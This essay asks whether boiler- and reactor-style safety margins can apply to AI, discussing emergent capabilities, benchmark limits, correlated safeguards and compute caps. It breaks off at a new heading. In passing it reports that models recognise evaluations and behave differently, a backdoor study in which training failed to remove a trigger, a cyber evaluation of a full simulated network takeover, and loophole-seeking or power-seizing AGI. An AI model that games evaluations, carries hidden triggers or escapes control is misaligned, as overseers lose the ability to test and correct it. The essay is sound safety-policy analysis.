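# Whether AI lacks the stable design parameters that conservative engineering rules require

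## How a conservative engineering rule works

A conservative engineering rule sets a much stricter limit than its writers think necessary, to allow for what they don't know. Regulators wrote such rules for boilers, nuclear reactors and aircraft, often before anyone could calculate how likely an accident was, and some people now want similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). One objection is that the older rules worked because the physics and designs of those machines were stable and engineers could list the ways they failed, whereas an AI model's abilities emerge unpredictably from its training. Supporters answer that rules can instead limit what goes into training, who gets access to a model, where people use it, and how its developer works. Both arguments depend on how the older rules work, and the steam boiler is the simplest example.

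### The boiler formula

The shell of a steam boiler is a steel cylinder with pressure inside it. American states limit that pressure by formula, and the South Dakota Legislature's *Maximum allowable working pressure* (1997) is a typical example:

allowed pressure = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

TS is the tensile strength of the plate, the pull at which the steel tears, in pounds per square inch (psi). The minimum thickness of the plate is t, and R is the inside radius of the shell, both in inches. E is the efficiency of the joint, the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. FS is the safety factor. South Dakota fixes TS at 55,000 psi and FS at 5.

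A boiler shell might be half an inch thick, with a radius of 30 inches and a seam 80% as strong as the plate. Multiplying 55,000 by 0.5 and by 0.8 gives 22,000, and dividing by 30 gives a predicted bursting pressure of about 733 psi. Dividing that by the safety factor of 5 gives about 147 psi, the highest pressure at which the owner may run the boiler.

Everything in the rule except the safety factor is ordinary mechanics. If the cylinder is divided lengthwise into two halves, the steam pushes them apart with a force of pressure × 2R on each inch of length, and two walls of thickness t hold them together with a force of at most 2 × TS × t × E. The shell tears when the steam's force reaches that maximum, at a pressure of TS × t × E / R. A wide boiler therefore bursts at a lower pressure than a narrow one made of the same plate. Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, gives the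 example of a cylinder that would burst at 30,000 psi with a two-inch radius and at 15,000 psi with a four-inch radius.

An inspector can measure the thickness and the radius and look up the rest. The link between these numbers and bursting is the same from one boiler to the next. A stable design parameter is a measurable property of a technology whose link to failure stays the same across units or models. That link holds only within stated conditions. For example, the Iowa Legislature's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2025), which covers power boilers installed before July 1983, lets inspectors assume a strength of 55,000 psi when the steel's strength is unknown, but only up to 650 degrees Fahrenheit.

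Iowa also limits boilers with welded seams to 15 psi, whatever the thickness of the plate, unless the builder X-rayed the welds and relieved the stresses in them. For a shell like the one above, skipping those steps would reduce the allowed pressure by about nine tenths.

The safety factor creates a safety margin, the gap between the load a thing may carry and the load engineers expect to break it. In the example, the predicted bursting pressure is five times the working pressure, which leaves a margin of about 587 psi. The plate could corrode from half an inch to a tenth of an inch before the formula predicted a burst at the working pressure of 147 psi. The margin could also absorb several smaller errors at once. If the steel were 20% weaker than the inspector thought, the plate 20% thinner and the joint efficiency 0.6 instead of 0.8, the predicted bursting pressure would drop to 352 psi,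 still more than twice the working pressure.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five things that a safety factor is meant to cover: higher loads than the designer foresaw, worse material, an imperfect theory of failure, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Statistics can describe variation in loads and materials, at least in principle. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own possible errors.

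An engineer normally sets a safety factor against a particular failure mode, or way a system can fail. Hansson notes that the same structure may need one factor against permanent deformation and another against fatigue. The boiler formula covers a shell tearing under pressure but not a safety valve that has jammed shut.

Regulators depend on inspection and on service experience, the record of how a design has performed in real use. The US rules for steam locomotives, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require safety valve tests every 92 service days, and a water-pressure test and interior inspection of the boiler every year. These checks are meant to reveal problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes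 evident failures from hidden ones. Drivers notice a flat tyre, for example, but may not notice a flat spare until they need it.

The factor can also vary. Iowa's minimum is 4, but the state requires 8 for horizontal tubular boilers with a continuous lap seam more than 12 feet long (a lap seam is one where one plate overlaps another). A factor of 8 would lower the limit in the worked example to about 92 psi. *UFC 3-430-07*, a manual for US military facilities, also sets a minimum of 4 for pressure vessels and requires the inspector to raise it if the vessel's condition makes that necessary.

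### Margins and probabilities

None of the numbers in the boiler formula is a probability. An inspector can apply the formula without knowing how often boilers burst, and a factor of 5 does not correspond to any particular chance of an accident. Two boilers with the same factor can carry quite different risks. A boiler is more likely to burst if its plate comes from a steel mill whose output varies a lot than if it comes from one whose output is very consistent.

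A probabilistic risk estimate sets out what could go wrong, how likely each event is and how bad the result would be. According to the engineer writing for MIRI, the highest risk that oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor entirely, because strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too and no single value of it has much engineering meaning.

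The logic is hard to fault, but the probability is difficult to estimate. Rare failures lie at the far ends of statistical distributions, where data are thinnest. Hansson points out that engineers often cannot tell from tests of a material whether its distribution is gamma or lognormal, two standard curves that nearly agree in the middle but can differ enormously at the ends. An engineer's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of failure may therefore depend mostly on which curve the engineer chose.

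Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis, to set priorities and compare safety measures, and safety factors, to deal with dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability.

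The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed most of its regulations without quantitative estimates of risk. According to its *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), nobody systematically quantified the probabilities of reactor accidents until 1975. The agency relied mostly on experience, testing programmes and expert judgement, which took account of engineering margins and successive layers of protection. The commission judged this approach successful and wanted risk estimates to supplement it. It declined to base decisions on those estimates alone, partly because a risk assessment may leave something out.

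### The design basis and the bounding assumption

A reactor can fail in too many ways for one formula to cover, so nuclear regulators added other tools, including the design basis, which is the fixed set of severe events that a plant or machine must be shown to withstand. The NRC's *Design-basis accident* defines one such event as an accident that a facility must survive without losing the systems necessary for public health and safety. Regulators consider likelihood when they choose the events, but according to the NRC white paper, they do so implicitly and without quantifying it. The designer then works through the resulting list, so an accident that nobody thought to include may get no analysis.

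A bounding assumption avoids part of that problem. Instead of listing every way a bad outcome could happen, engineers assume a deliberately pessimistic outcome. The old American rule on where to build reactors, which the NRC says governs power reactor applications from before January 10, 1997, has an example. A footnote in FindLaw's text of the rule directs the applicant to assume a release of radioactive material at least as hazardous as that from any credible accident. This has generally meant assuming a substantial meltdown of the core.

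The applicant does not have to explain how the core melted. Starting from the release, the applicant uses the containment building's expected leak rate and the local weather to calculate a set of distances. A person who stands at the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours must receive no more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body and no more than 300 rem to the thyroid. The nearest population centre must be at least one and a third times as far away as the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone. The pessimistic assumption about the release has a physical basis, since a core contains a finite amount of radioactive material that engineers can calculate.

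### How developers make and test an AI model

The AI models in question are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is an adjustable number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers arrive at them. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of data, much of it text and images from the internet.

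In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever it makes a mistake to improve its performance. A language model's only task at this stage may be to predict the next word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

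Developers fine-tune the model later, as part of post-training. They train it further on chosen examples, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they do not. They usually alternate this training with tests until the model behaves as they want. Then they connect it to other software, such as filters that block harmful content or tools that let it browse the web and operate a computer.

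Programmers never write a list of what an AI model will be able to do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes current models as "grown" from compute and data, and points out that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic from which to derive its behaviour. A boiler designer can calculate a boiler's strength from the chosen thickness, but an AI developer chooses the data, compute and training methods and then has to run tests to find out what the finished model can do.

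Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call its ability to turn software flaws into working attacks a step-change over earlier models. They give this as one of the main reasons Anthropic held back from a general release.

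In AI, a capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to do it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes one. The institute built a simulated company network and laid out a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Testers gave the model access to the network and directed it to attack. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model averaged 16.

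Such a score depends partly on how much effort the testers make. The AI Security Institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the cap. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

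A success therefore proves that the model has an ability, at least in the test setting, but a failure does not prove that it lacks one. The model might have succeeded with more tokens or better instructions. It might also have recognised the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly identify evaluations and behave differently in them. The score also does not measure risk. Touzet and colleagues treat it as one input to a risk estimate, which must also account for who might use the model, against what target, and how that use would lead to harm.

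A regulator who wanted to write a similar rule for AI would need a counterpart for each term in the boiler formula. Pressure is the quantity the rule limits, and its counterpart could be training compute, the number of people with access or the range of permitted uses. The counterparts of plate strength, thickness and joint efficiency would measure how much a model and its safeguards can take before serious harm results. The counterpart of the radius would be a feature that makes the same load more dangerous in one model than in another. The safety factor divides a predicted breaking point, so the regulator would also need to predict one for AI. Which measurable properties of an AI model could serve as these counterparts, and would their link to harm still hold for the next model?

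## The argument that AI has no stable quantity to put a margin on

Critics of engineering-style rules for AI think that no property of a model could do the job that plate thickness does for a boiler. No single author makes the whole case, but several make parts of it, and at its strongest it goes like this:

1. A safety margin needs a stable design parameter, something measurable with a fixed link to failure.
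2. Engineers must be able to list the hazards, because a regulator cannot set a limit against a failure that nobody has thought of.
3. Where no single safeguard is good enough, several together will be good enough only if they fail independently.
4. AI meets none of these conditions. Nobody knows which measurable features of a model lead to harm, developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and the methods for making models safe tend to fail in the same circumstances.
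5. So nobody can write a conservative rule for AI like the ones for boilers, reactors and aircraft. Any number in it would be a guess, and calling the result a safety margin would make people feel safer than they are.

If a margin needs a stable parameter and AI has none, that is enough to show that engineers cannot set a margin for AI. But engineers have other tools, such as the design basis and the layers of protection for reactors. The conditions about hazards and safeguards matter because a critic has to rule out those tools too.

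### Why a crash test works

Governments draw conclusions about millions of later collisions from crash tests of a few cars at a set speed. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that this works only because a theory of cause and effect supports it. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Drug regulators likewise have biological reasons to think that a patient's weight affects how a dose works, so they can learn something about future patients of a given weight from a trial on patients of that weight.

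Neural networks have no such theory. Training leads a network to rely on any pattern in the data that improves its predictions, including coincidental ones. Stanovsky and colleagues cite models that answered yes to every question containing the words "Do you see a" and others that labelled every sports picture as tennis.

They also imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy with six requests, three dangerous and three safe. One dangerous request is for help to build a bomb, and one safe request is for a chocolate cake recipe. All three dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A model that refuses whenever that word appears gets a perfect score, but it might still answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

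Six requests are too few for a good test, and a longer test would catch this particular mistake. Stanovsky and colleagues think that no benchmark is long enough, because regulators don't know what else the model relies on and so can't choose representative questions. That seems too strong. As they acknowledge, approved drugs have side effects that nobody can explain. If the patients in a trial resemble the patients who will take the drug, the results apply to those patients whether or not anyone understands the mechanism. A benchmark could work the same way if its questions resembled the ones people would later ask. But nobody can draw a random sample of next year's requests, and some users will be searching for wording that gets past the model's defences. A good score is therefore stronger evidence about conditions like those of the test than about any others.

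Mathematical proof could in principle close the gap, but Stanovsky and colleagues expect little from it at the scale of modern networks. Even checking that a language model begins every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it.

### Parnas on missile-defence software

A version of this argument is decades older than today's language models. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the plan's software.

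Parnas wrote that most traditional engineering products are continuous, meaning that a small change in input produces a correspondingly small change in output. In the earlier boiler example, the formula allows about 147 psi for a 0.5-inch plate and about 117 psi for a 0.4-inch plate. For a 0.45-inch plate, it allows 132 psi, exactly halfway between. An engineer who has tested the two ends can estimate the values between them by interpolation and be confident that nothing odd happens there.

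Software gives no such assurance. A common kind of counter in computer programs works for every value up to 32,767, then flips to a large negative number at the next step. Ten thousand successful tests below that value would not reveal the problem. Engineers could test every possible state of early digital machines because there were few of them. Computer chips have vast numbers of states, but they consist of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test fully. Software also has a vast number of states but lacks this repetition. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

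The same gap weakens the evidence from service experience. Decades of safe running with one boiler are good evidence that another with a slightly thicker plate is safe. *The “Small” Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety* (2019), a blog post on self-driving vehicles, warns that changing a single character of code can cause a catastrophic failure. A program's good safety record therefore doesn't carry over to a new version unless engineers analyse the change very rigorously or validate the program again.

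Researchers have since found ways to narrow the gap. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) combined tests with a proof that a function is monotonic, meaning that its output never changes direction as its input rises. Two test results then limit what the output can be for any input between them. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary, introduces work on proving that programs are continuous. For each function they cover, such proofs provide part of the assurance that a boiler inspector gets from physics.

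Parnas's argument fits neural networks awkwardly, but his conclusion still holds for a model's responses to requests. A network is made of multiplications, additions and simple continuous functions, so its output is a continuous function of its numerical inputs. But that function can be extremely steep, and regulators care about words and actions. Replacing one word of a request with another is a discrete change, and it can turn a refusal into compliance. Whether a model's abilities rise smoothly with training compute is a separate question, which would matter more to a regulator who wanted to cap compute.

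Parnas also had a low opinion of the AI of 1985. Programmers built it largely from rules of thumb, adding a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones missed. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. Modern models learn from data instead, but their developers also work largely by trial and error, which was the part of the older method he distrusted.

### Hazards that nobody listed

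Engineers without a good formula can still list what might go wrong. They can work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it (fault tree analysis), or forwards from the failure of each component to its effects (failure mode and effects analysis). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how traditional safety cases depend on such lists. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a traditional one, engineers specify the system, identify its hazards and show that they have dealt with each. The argument then mostly stands until the next design change or certification.

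AI developers can't start from such a list, because they learn what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues describe two further problems. Evaluators often have no right answer to check a model against, so they argue that it is no worse than the people or systems it would replace, even though nobody may ever have certified those people or systems. Many companies also build products on models they don't own, and the owners can update those models without notice.

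Lee and colleagues don't think these problems make safety cases unworkable. Traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual changes in use. They want to extend the method with reusable templates and update each case as new test results arrive.

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) write in *When code isn't law* that nobody can directly analyse or specify a deep-learning system, or audit it against regulations, because its behaviour emerges unpredictably from training instead of from intentional design. How unpredictable AI abilities are overall is an empirical question, but this part of the objection holds if there are even a few important surprises. Claude Mythos Preview's security skills look like one, because Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks.

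*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by Steven Byrnes, gives the most detailed account of what engineers would need. Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a very capable person can. He previously spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't work on those projects and says he is no real expert, but he saw how the teams worked.

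Those teams knew exactly what their device had to do. A sensor, for example, might have to report a quantity every few milliseconds, with noise within a stated limit. They also knew the environment the device would face, including the temperatures, vibrations and radiation, and had models that predicted the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its parts. They tested it mainly to compare long lists of measurements with those predictions. They learned much more this way than from a simple pass, because any mismatch could reveal something the models had left out.

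Byrnes then imagines an owner who tells an AGI to found a company and run it for decades, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI with this job would be valuable because it could do things its owner didn't know how to specify. The engineers would know neither the task nor the environment, and nobody has a model of such a system that could predict its test results.

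Byrnes considers two possible solutions. The engineers could specify only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable system could find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to build a system that reliably respects the spirit of even one. Alternatively, developers could improve AI gradually and fix problems as they appear. Byrnes compares this to testing a nuclear weapon at a tenth of the yield to find out whether the full-yield weapon would ignite the atmosphere. The smaller test could go well without settling the question. In crash testing, a laboratory tests a severe crash and draws conclusions about milder ones, whereas safe tests of an AGI would have to be milder than the situations it would later face.

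This argument is strongest when applied to very autonomous systems. One reader of the essay suggested aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that this was like engineering a car for a dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. The comparison is fair if developers are going to release their models into uncontrolled settings, but a regulator could require some models to stay in controlled ones. Another reader pointed out that chatbot developers already write long specifications of how a model should respond to, for example, questions about medicine or bioweapons.

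### The curse of flexibility

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) traces the difficulty to software in general. His chapter applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the study of accidents in whole systems of machines, people and institutions. Leveson's "curse of flexibility" starts from the fact that software has no physical constraints, such as the strength of metal that limits how big a boiler can get. Programmers can keep adding functions almost indefinitely, so the limit becomes how much of the result people can understand.

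According to Leveson, nearly all serious accidents involving software over a twenty-year period came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The worst cases arose when nobody understood what the software should do, or even what it should not do. A program can therefore be perfectly reliable and still be dangerous. Dobbe regards large language models as an extreme case. He calls them unsafe by design because they are so complex and flexible, and because developers struggle so much to impose reasonable safety requirements on them.

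This complaint differs from the one about emergence, because even if developers could forecast every ability of their next model, they would still lack a statement of what it should and should not do. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, goes further, saying that the inherent risks of the most advanced models have nothing to do with their capabilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with a model that can take over a simulated company network from start to finish.

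Dobbe's chapter also contains the best reply to the claim that engineers must list every hazard. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Engineers can often name such states without knowing everything that might cause them. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. American investigators found that the design had let the driver rely too much on the automation. Dobbe suggests two kinds of constraint. First, the carmaker could prevent drivers from disengaging from driving for long periods. Second, it could either make the vision system detect predictable events, such as a crossing truck, or restrict the system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. That restriction would work even if engineers had not listed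 every way a camera can misread a road.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tried something similar. *Engineering a Safer World*, an online essay with the same title as Leveson's main book, reports that staff there used her work as a starting point for some of their risk modelling. Dobbe warns that AI's flexibility makes even this approach hard to apply. He thinks the approach may be most useful for showing people when not to use AI at all.

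The critics have a stronger point about bounding assumptions, the other way to avoid a complete list. Engineers can calculate how much radioactive material a reactor core holds, but nobody can calculate the most harm an AI model could do, because that depends on who uses the model and what they connect it to. A regulator would have to create a maximum by limiting both.

### Safeguards that fail together

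Engineers often install several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes, a strategy called defence in depth. Parnas doubted that this would work for missile defence. He had seen software cope well with failures only when designers could predict the likely failures from past experience, component failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. The missile-defence software met none of these conditions.

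Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether AI safeguards fail independently. They compare relying on one technique that fails 1% of the time with relying on ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail at once is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times the failure rate of the single technique.

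The good result disappears long before the techniques become perfectly correlated. Suppose that a shared cause disables all ten techniques one time in a hundred, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance of total failure is then at least 1 in 100, which is a hundred million times higher than before. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely help.

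Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. These include training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and altering a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. They compared these techniques with seven general failure modes. One is that developers may refuse to accept the "safety tax", the money or performance given up to make a system safe, and so may skip every technique that imposes one. Another is a sudden jump in capability, which could make a model too capable for several of the techniques to work.

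They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical, so it does not measure how often any two techniques fail together. They do cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which a model had a "backdoor" that made it misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. Three standard training methods together could not reliably remove the backdoor.

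One reader of Byrnes's essay was more hopeful, because a data centre would hold many AIs and the well-behaved majority could keep the few bad ones in check. That would work if each AI misbehaved independently of the others, but copies of one model have the same weights, so as safeguards they are about as far from independent as possible.

For regulation, it matters that Dung and Mai looked only at techniques that shape the model itself, through training or design. They left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, which they call promising additions because they work so differently. For example, a rule about who may use a model would not fail just because the human ratings used to train the model were wrong. Dung and Mai give a good reason not to count seven training techniques as seven independent layers, but their results don't show that every safeguard for AI would fail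 at once.

### What the critics want instead

Most of these authors want strict rules for AI. Judge and colleagues would keep the expert agency, which they think succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. They want consolidated authority, licensing, compulsory disclosures about training data and models, formal verification of systems' behaviour, and the power to intervene quickly. The agency would contain the risks of today's opaque models while researchers worked on designs they could prove safe. Because nobody can analyse today's systems, an agency that took the verification requirement seriously would presumably have to refuse licences for the riskiest uses until better designs existed.

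Stanovsky and colleagues propose that a human should approve the decisions of any deep-learning system in a high-risk use. For low-risk uses, regulators would require an explicit statement of how the system can fail and a warning that nobody can fully prevent these failures. The rule for high-risk uses is already conservative. It allows for what nobody knows about the model by banning autonomous decisions across the whole class of uses, and it doesn't require any measurement of the model.

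Byrnes thinks AGI needs high-reliability engineering at the bare minimum, and that such engineering is impossible for AGI at present. His former colleagues could not test their sensor in the Sun's atmosphere before launch, and it worked the first time because they understood it so well. An AGI that could seize power irreversibly would also have to work the first time. He doesn't know how anyone could understand AGI that well, and he doubts AI companies have the ability or the desire to try.

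Some critics want to abandon the engineering model. In an interview with AEI, an American think tank, Bronwyn Howell wondered whether AI needs something closer to Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes that critics often call the two fields too different to compare. For instance, nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why.

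The objection is therefore weakest in its last step, which concludes that nobody can set a strict limit. If its premises are true, nobody can calculate a safety margin for AI the way an inspector does for a boiler. But a regulator could still choose a strict limit without knowing how far it lies from the point of failure, although it would be much harder to say whether the limit was too strict or too loose.

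### Whether inscrutability is a choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that anyone has to accept an opaque system. He argues that people can always understand a system at some level. They can ask what its designers meant it to do and why they built it that way, and they can study its inputs, outputs and effects. Anyone who deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can demand the reasons for that decision.

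Kroll concedes that machine-learning systems are generally hard to understand mechanically. But he regards the opacity as the developers' choice, perhaps a lazy one, if they apply these methods to data without asking what the results should capture. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. He points out that the law holds doctors to a standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome either.

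Kroll does not accept complexity as an excuse, because aviation systems are complex and still come with robust guarantees. Engineers in such fields start from invariants, properties that must always hold. One invariant might be that a pilot's control moves the corresponding surface on the aircraft. The engineers then work out what this requires, such as several actuators on each surface in case one fails.

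He disputes the claim that AI cannot meet the conditions, but not the premise that a margin needs a stable parameter. His argument is strongest on listing hazards, because a developer who has to state a system's purpose and the properties that must always hold has largely defined what would count as a failure. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes tracing requirements and responsibilities among the lessons from past engineering disasters that AI developers have not learned.

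Kroll says less about the link between measurements and failure. He imagines a lending model that has learned to judge borrowers by their clothes, which may well correlate with income but don't make anybody creditworthy. Careful validation should catch such a model, and the lender should then reject it. The toy that refuses any request containing "help" has the same flaw. Kroll thinks that developers can find these flaws if they try, while Stanovsky and colleagues think that nobody can know whether they have found them all. Kroll's argument is much stronger for a system with one stated job, such as a lending model, where a bank can at least check the handful of facts that ought to matter. A general-purpose language model has no such short list, and its developer may not know what customers will use it for.

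He says little about safeguards that share a weakness. Extra actuators protect an aircraft when one breaks, but they don't help if they all receive the same faulty instruction.

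## Limits on what goes into training

An AI developer knows roughly how much compute and data a training run will use before the run starts, just as a boiler maker knows how thick the plate is before the boiler is used. A regulator could therefore cap the compute or ban certain data, and enforce the rule before the model exists, without having to find out what the model can do.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for regulating compute because training an advanced model requires a great deal of it, it can be measured objectively, and a government that tracks it can intervene early. A cap on compute would also cover dangers that nobody has listed, provided that only large training runs can produce them. In that respect it resembles the bounding assumption for reactors, which covers a meltdown whatever its cause.

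Training is also the easiest stage to police. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so no government could be sure that a rival had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

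An inspector can measure a boiler's plate, but AI regulators have to rely on developers to report how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check these figures. The bigger difficulty is that the link between compute and danger changes every year.

### Triggers, licensing lines and caps

The mildest kind of compute threshold triggers further duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict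 their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including their later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The law does not limit the size of the models anyone may train. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require safety frameworks from large developers with the same minimum revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

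MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes both a licensing line, above which developers need permission to train, and a hard cap, above which training is banned. A coalition led by the United States and China would approve and monitor every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and ban anything larger. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight treaty proposals, also lists a separate cap of 10^23 operations on post-training in MIRI's plan.

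Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to set the cap low. Their cap of 10^24 operations would ban training that developers have already done, such as that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24. Three other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* name a cap, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The strictest and loosest caps therefore differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas the usual safety factors for boilers in Iowa and South Dakota are 4 and 5.

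Whether a threshold is too high or too low depends on its purpose. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher one. A higher threshold makes sense if the aim is to pick out the few most advanced models, because the largest training runs keep growing. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should be lowered, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but as of April it had not committed to doing so.

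### How long a margin lasts

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute buys. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at D operations with today's methods, and that a regulator sets the cap M times lower, at D / M. If efficiency grows g-fold each year, a dangerous model will need only D / g^t operations after t years. The margin is gone once that number has fallen to the cap:

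D / g^t = D / M, so t = ln M / ln g

With M = 10 and g = 3, the margin lasts about 2.1 years. With M = 100, it lasts about 4.2 years, so making the margin ten times wider adds only about 2.1 years. A boiler's margin of 5 would last less than 18 months.

The value of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate covers only pre-training. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on the study, gave a higher estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

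| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | A margin of 10 lasts | A margin of 100 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 | 7 months | 14 months |

MIRI's plan would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At half their top speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second each, those chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model fell tenfold each year, after two years it would be only 10^22, which the same chips could perform in about two weeks.

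A regulator could preserve the margin by lowering the cap g-fold every year, much as an inspector lowers a boiler's permitted pressure when the plate has corroded. This works for boilers because the inspector can measure the plate. A regulator who lowered the cap threefold a year when efficiency was really growing tenfold would still lose a margin of 10 in less than two years. Assuming a high g would be cautious, but if g were set at 50, the cap would fall from 10^24 to 2 × 10^22 after one year and would soon cover training runs too small for anyone to police.

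### Why the estimates differ so much

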